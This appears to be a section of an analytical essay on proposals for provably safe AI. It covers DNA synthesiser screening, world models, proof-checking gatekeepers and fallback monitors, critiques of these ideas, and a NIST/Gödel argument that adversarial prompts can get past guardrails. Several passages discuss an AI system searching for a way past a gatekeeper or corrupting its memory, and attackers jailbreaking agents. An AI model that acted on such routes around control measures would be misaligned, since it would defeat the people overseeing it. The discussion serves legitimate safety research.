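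The first property to prove about the DNA synthesizer is that it cannot make certain pathogens. The specification requires that no strand it makes contains a sequence from a forbidden list, *L*. The world model describes the machine itself, including which signals open which valves, which base each valve adds, and how often the chemistry adds a wrong one. The verifier has to show that the control program checks every order against *L* before it opens a valve, and that nothing else can open the valves. This resembles a proof about a hypervisor, with some chemistry added. Because of the chemical errors, the theorem must either cover only the sequence the machine is instructed to build or include a probability. It also doesn't rule out dangerous sequences that are missing from *L*.

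Under the second, far more ambitious theorem, the machine must reject any sequence that could help someone make a pathogen, a toxic chemical or another harmful substance, and accept those that promote health. The world model now describes how molecular structure relates to disease. An AI "bioengineering agent" would act as the verifier, showing that the risk of harmful use is below a cautious limit. People could not screen sequences against a complete list, because there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, sequences of just 100 bases.

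Omohundro has since explained that he and Tegmark had a simpler machine in mind, which makes only sequences that a biosafety board has approved. This machine needs no model of disease, and it would be safe even against pathogens nobody has thought of, provided the board made no mistakes. However, it would not make any new sequence until the board had reviewed it, and researchers often want a synthesiser to make something new. Critics still had good reason to read the original proposal more broadly, since it called for design programs to prove that their designs were safe for humans.

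### Unknown biology and missing precedents

Andrew Dickson, in an essay, and Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk, have criticized the broad version in detail. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the framework, calls theirs the most substantive critiques.

Dickson first objects that a proof needs rules, and biology has no complete set of them. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating all of them for a year would take about 10¹⁸ times as much work, even if each were as simple as that cell.

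His second objection is that even perfect rules would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Google scientists spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would produce 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote, where they say that nobody could deduce from physics alone whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells.

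Dickson also points out that no existing car or drone comes with a proof that it cannot hurt anyone, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but that proof covered only faults within the program, not the landing itself or even a defective transistor in the computer. He cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave most of the risk.

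The lack of precedents is weaker evidence than it was, because AI systems have since written proofs that were impractical for people to write. It still counts heavily against the world models, because AI provers do not supply them. Dickson doubts that AGI would supply them soon either. He argues that an AGI would match human experts, who have already spent millions of hours on these problems. He underrates what thousands of fast copies of an AGI could do, as the 11-day proof of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests. But biological models also need experiments, and how fast cells grow limits the speed of those experiments.

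Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that the DNA proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He estimates that the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown. He thinks a world model only shifts the problem to convincing everyone else that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or would not happen. His other technical objection is that even a small language model has far too many weights to verify.

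### Gatekeepers and competitors

Omohundro agrees that verifying the weights of a large transformer is unlikely to be practical. He proposes instead to verify a gatekeeper that controls which of the network's actions reach the world. Like the shield, the gatekeeper works whatever the network has learned, but it requires a proof with each proposed action and blocks the action if the proof fails. This answers the objection about scale but not the one about biology, since the network still needs a model of disease to prove anything about disease.

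Hatfield-Dodds also objects that learned systems will outcompete verified ones. Global standards could prevent this. Tegmark and Omohundro want standards that stop powerful hardware from running any program without a suitable proof, much as regulators keep untested drugs off the market, so that a company could gain nothing by skipping the proof. But one ordinary synthesiser outside the scheme could still make the virus, and ARIA changed its programme partly because it thought timely international agreement had become less likely.

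### Bounds instead of certainty

Dickson says he would find the claims much more reasonable if advocates wanted only rough estimates of failure rates, but he thinks most of them want to guarantee a rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that this misdescribes the framework, because its specifications may include probabilities of harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example of such a guarantee. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that a system is safe for *n* steps according to the model. Then

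probability of staying safe ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose a synthesiser screens 10,000 orders a day and ε is one in a million. The guaranteed probability that it stays safe is about 99% over one day, but only 2.6% over a year, or 3.65 million orders. The machine may be much safer than that, because a wrong prediction does not always lead to harm, but a 2.6% guarantee is too weak to be useful.

Somebody also has to estimate ε, and the guarantee is no more reliable than that estimate, which is hardest to make when there is an adversary. If a model is wrong about one order in a million, ordinary customers will rarely find the error, but an attacker, or an AI system searching for a way past the gatekeeper, will look for that order. So ε must hold for the worst order anyone could find, and past experience with ordinary customers is little help in estimating it.

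The co-author's reply relies more on caution than on probability. A model can be vague without being wrong, for instance if it predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Let *R* be the set of things that can really happen and *M* the set of things the model allows. If *M* contains all of *R*, formal-methods researchers call *M* a sound overapproximation. If everything in *M* is also safe, then whatever really happens is safe. This method does not require complete data about starting conditions, so it answers Dickson's second objection wherever engineers can find a suitable *M*.

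Proofs can cover the effects of many machines on the world. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, engineers have built adequate world models by hand for aircraft controllers, whose surroundings are known or controllable. For DNA, however, a cautious model has to treat every sequence that biologists don't understand as possibly harmful. A DNA synthesiser that relied on such a model would approve only familiar sequences, much like one restricted to a biosafety board's list.

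People are even harder to model than cells. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing each person by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. But a set that covers everything a person might do includes reading a page about garden plants and using it to poison a relative, so the verifier would have to reject the page. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI will not exploit it. Nobody has given a convincing answer. Another commenter calls the idea of useful overapproximations "risible", which goes too far, given that they have worked for aircraft controllers.

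Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more general reason for optimism. They argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is not very persuasive, because a gatekeeper has to predict the effects of everything it allows, while an attacker needs to predict only one route well and can correct mistakes along the way. An accurate model might also exist only as weights inside the AI system, where nobody could audit it.

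The co-author's reply also proposes monitoring the real world and switching to a simpler backup controller if it departs from the model's predictions. The verifier then has to prove only that the backup could still recover from the system's state over the next few steps, which is much easier than proving that the main system is safe for ever. Because the guarantee is conditional on the model, it makes sense to check the model, although one critic objected that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This arrangement suits a drone that can land when something goes wrong, but it is much less helpful for a synthesiser, because nobody may notice a mistake until the strand has left the building.

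Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Bridge engineers still work with estimates and safety margins, so their success supports the use of good models more than the use of proofs.

### Gödel and the guardrails

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publicised a result that seems to rule out guarantees altogether. *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* quotes NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev as saying that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts", which are messages written to make a model break its rules. NIST says the proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any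 consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

The theorem itself is narrower. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) uses the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's argument. In this argument, *K*(*x*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints the string *x*. Most long strings have no short program, so "*K*(*x*) > 1,000,000" is true of nearly all strings of two million bits.

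If a checker could verify a proof of one of these statements, a program could search through all possible proofs until it found one that the checker accepted, then print the string *x*. The search might take 10,000 bits of code, plus 20 bits to write down the number one million. A program of 10,020 bits would therefore print a string that supposedly needs a program of more than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so a sound checker never accepts such a proof, even though countless statements of this kind are true.

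Vassilev applies this argument to prompts that a policy forbids, but it does not support his conclusion that some adversarial prompt will get past any policy. The unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that print a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful. He also defines the set of prompts in the proof as those the policy blocks, so none of them has got past it. A chatbot that refuses every message satisfies the theorem's assumptions, yet no adversarial prompt can get past its policy.

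This argument assumes prompts of unlimited length, so Vassilev adds a theorem for real systems, which have a maximum prompt length. In one case of its proof, short programs can print every forbidden prompt, and the statement that the checker fails to prove is false. A correct checker should not prove a false statement, so that case reveals no limitation.

NIST's practical advice is still good. It recommends that developers search constantly for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails and prepare to recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Past attacks support this advice better than the theorem does. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which attackers eventually made nearly every AI agent break its rules, although most individual attempts failed. Even if attackers can always get past a guardrail that interprets language, no prompt can make a device exceed a proved limit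 on outgoing data, because the device only counts bytes.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Rice's theorem. The theorem rules out any single procedure that correctly decides, for every program, whether its behavior has a given non-trivial property. This limit also applies to kernels and compilers. The seL4 team could still verify their kernel because they needed a proof about only one program and could change that program when the proof got stuck. Omohundro likewise says that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software because they can design software to be verifiable.

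A gatekeeper can likewise reject every program that lacks a proof, including some that are safe. For example, a program might search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and erase the disk if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, which nobody has proved, so the gatekeeper would reject it. Rejecting this program would be no great loss, but the loss would be large if the most useful AI systems were equally hard to prove safe. Large trained networks may be, since nobody designed them with a proof in mind.

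Omohundro has also used Gödel to argue the opposite case. He takes an earlier result, Gödel's completeness theorem, to imply that if a system has a safety property, a formal proof of it exists. But that theorem covers only statements that follow from a given set of axioms. The Goldbach program could be safe even if no proof from the usual axioms existed, and a synthesiser's safety depends on facts about human cells that nobody has written down as axioms. Gödel's theorems therefore don't guarantee that a safe system has a safety proof, though they don't rule out proofs about well-designed systems.

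### The same objections applied to compilers and kernels

Most of these objections are much weaker against Irving's targets.

| Objection | Effects of AI on the world | Compilers and kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a complete set of rules | Strong for biology and human behaviour | Weak: people designed the processor and the language, though their descriptions are often imprecise |
| Data on starting conditions is missing | Strong, except where a cautious model is enough | Weak: the machine starts in a state its designers chose |
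| Nobody has done anything comparable | Strong | Weak: seL4, CompCert and xv6 exist, though all are far smaller |
| Nobody can define harm | Strong | Does not apply to memory safety |
| Neural networks are too large to verify | Strong for the network, weak for a gatekeeper | Does not apply |
| Competitors will skip the proof | Strong without regulation | Moderate: proofs cost money, but verified code can run nearly as fast |
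| Reality may differ from the model | Strong | Moderate: hardware faults and side channels |
| Rice's and Gödel's theorems | Weak for systems designed to be provable | Weak for the same reason |

The objection that reality may differ from the model matters in practice for kernels. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. On some memory chips, for example, a program that repeatedly reads one row can change bits in the next row. A kernel's proof usually assumes that memory changes only when a program writes to it.

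Dickson adds that a proof about a synthesiser does not show that the physical machine matches the one in the proof. He expects any such guarantee to require intensive, continuous physical inspections. Software has a milder form of this problem. An operator can compare a verified program with the installed copy byte by byte, or use hardware attestation, but both methods still depend on trusting a chip that nobody can easily inspect.

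Some theorems about software also need a model of the outside world, so the difference between the two ambitions is not simply software versus biology. To prove that nobody can hijack a mail server, engineers need a model of the server and its hardware. But they would need a model of every computer the server might contact, including bugs nobody has found, to prove that it never damages anyone else's computer. Even an ordinary message could crash a badly written program on one of those computers.

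Tegmark and Omohundro's plan also depends on the kind of proof that Irving wants. A gatekeeper has to run on an operating system and a chip, and an AI system that could corrupt the gatekeeper's memory could change its verdict. Irving's proofs do not depend on their plan, since a proof of memory safety for Linux would be just as useful if nobody ever modelled a human cell. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend starting with tasks that need only simple specifications, such as building computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and expect these to be worthwhile even if their most ambitious proposals fail.
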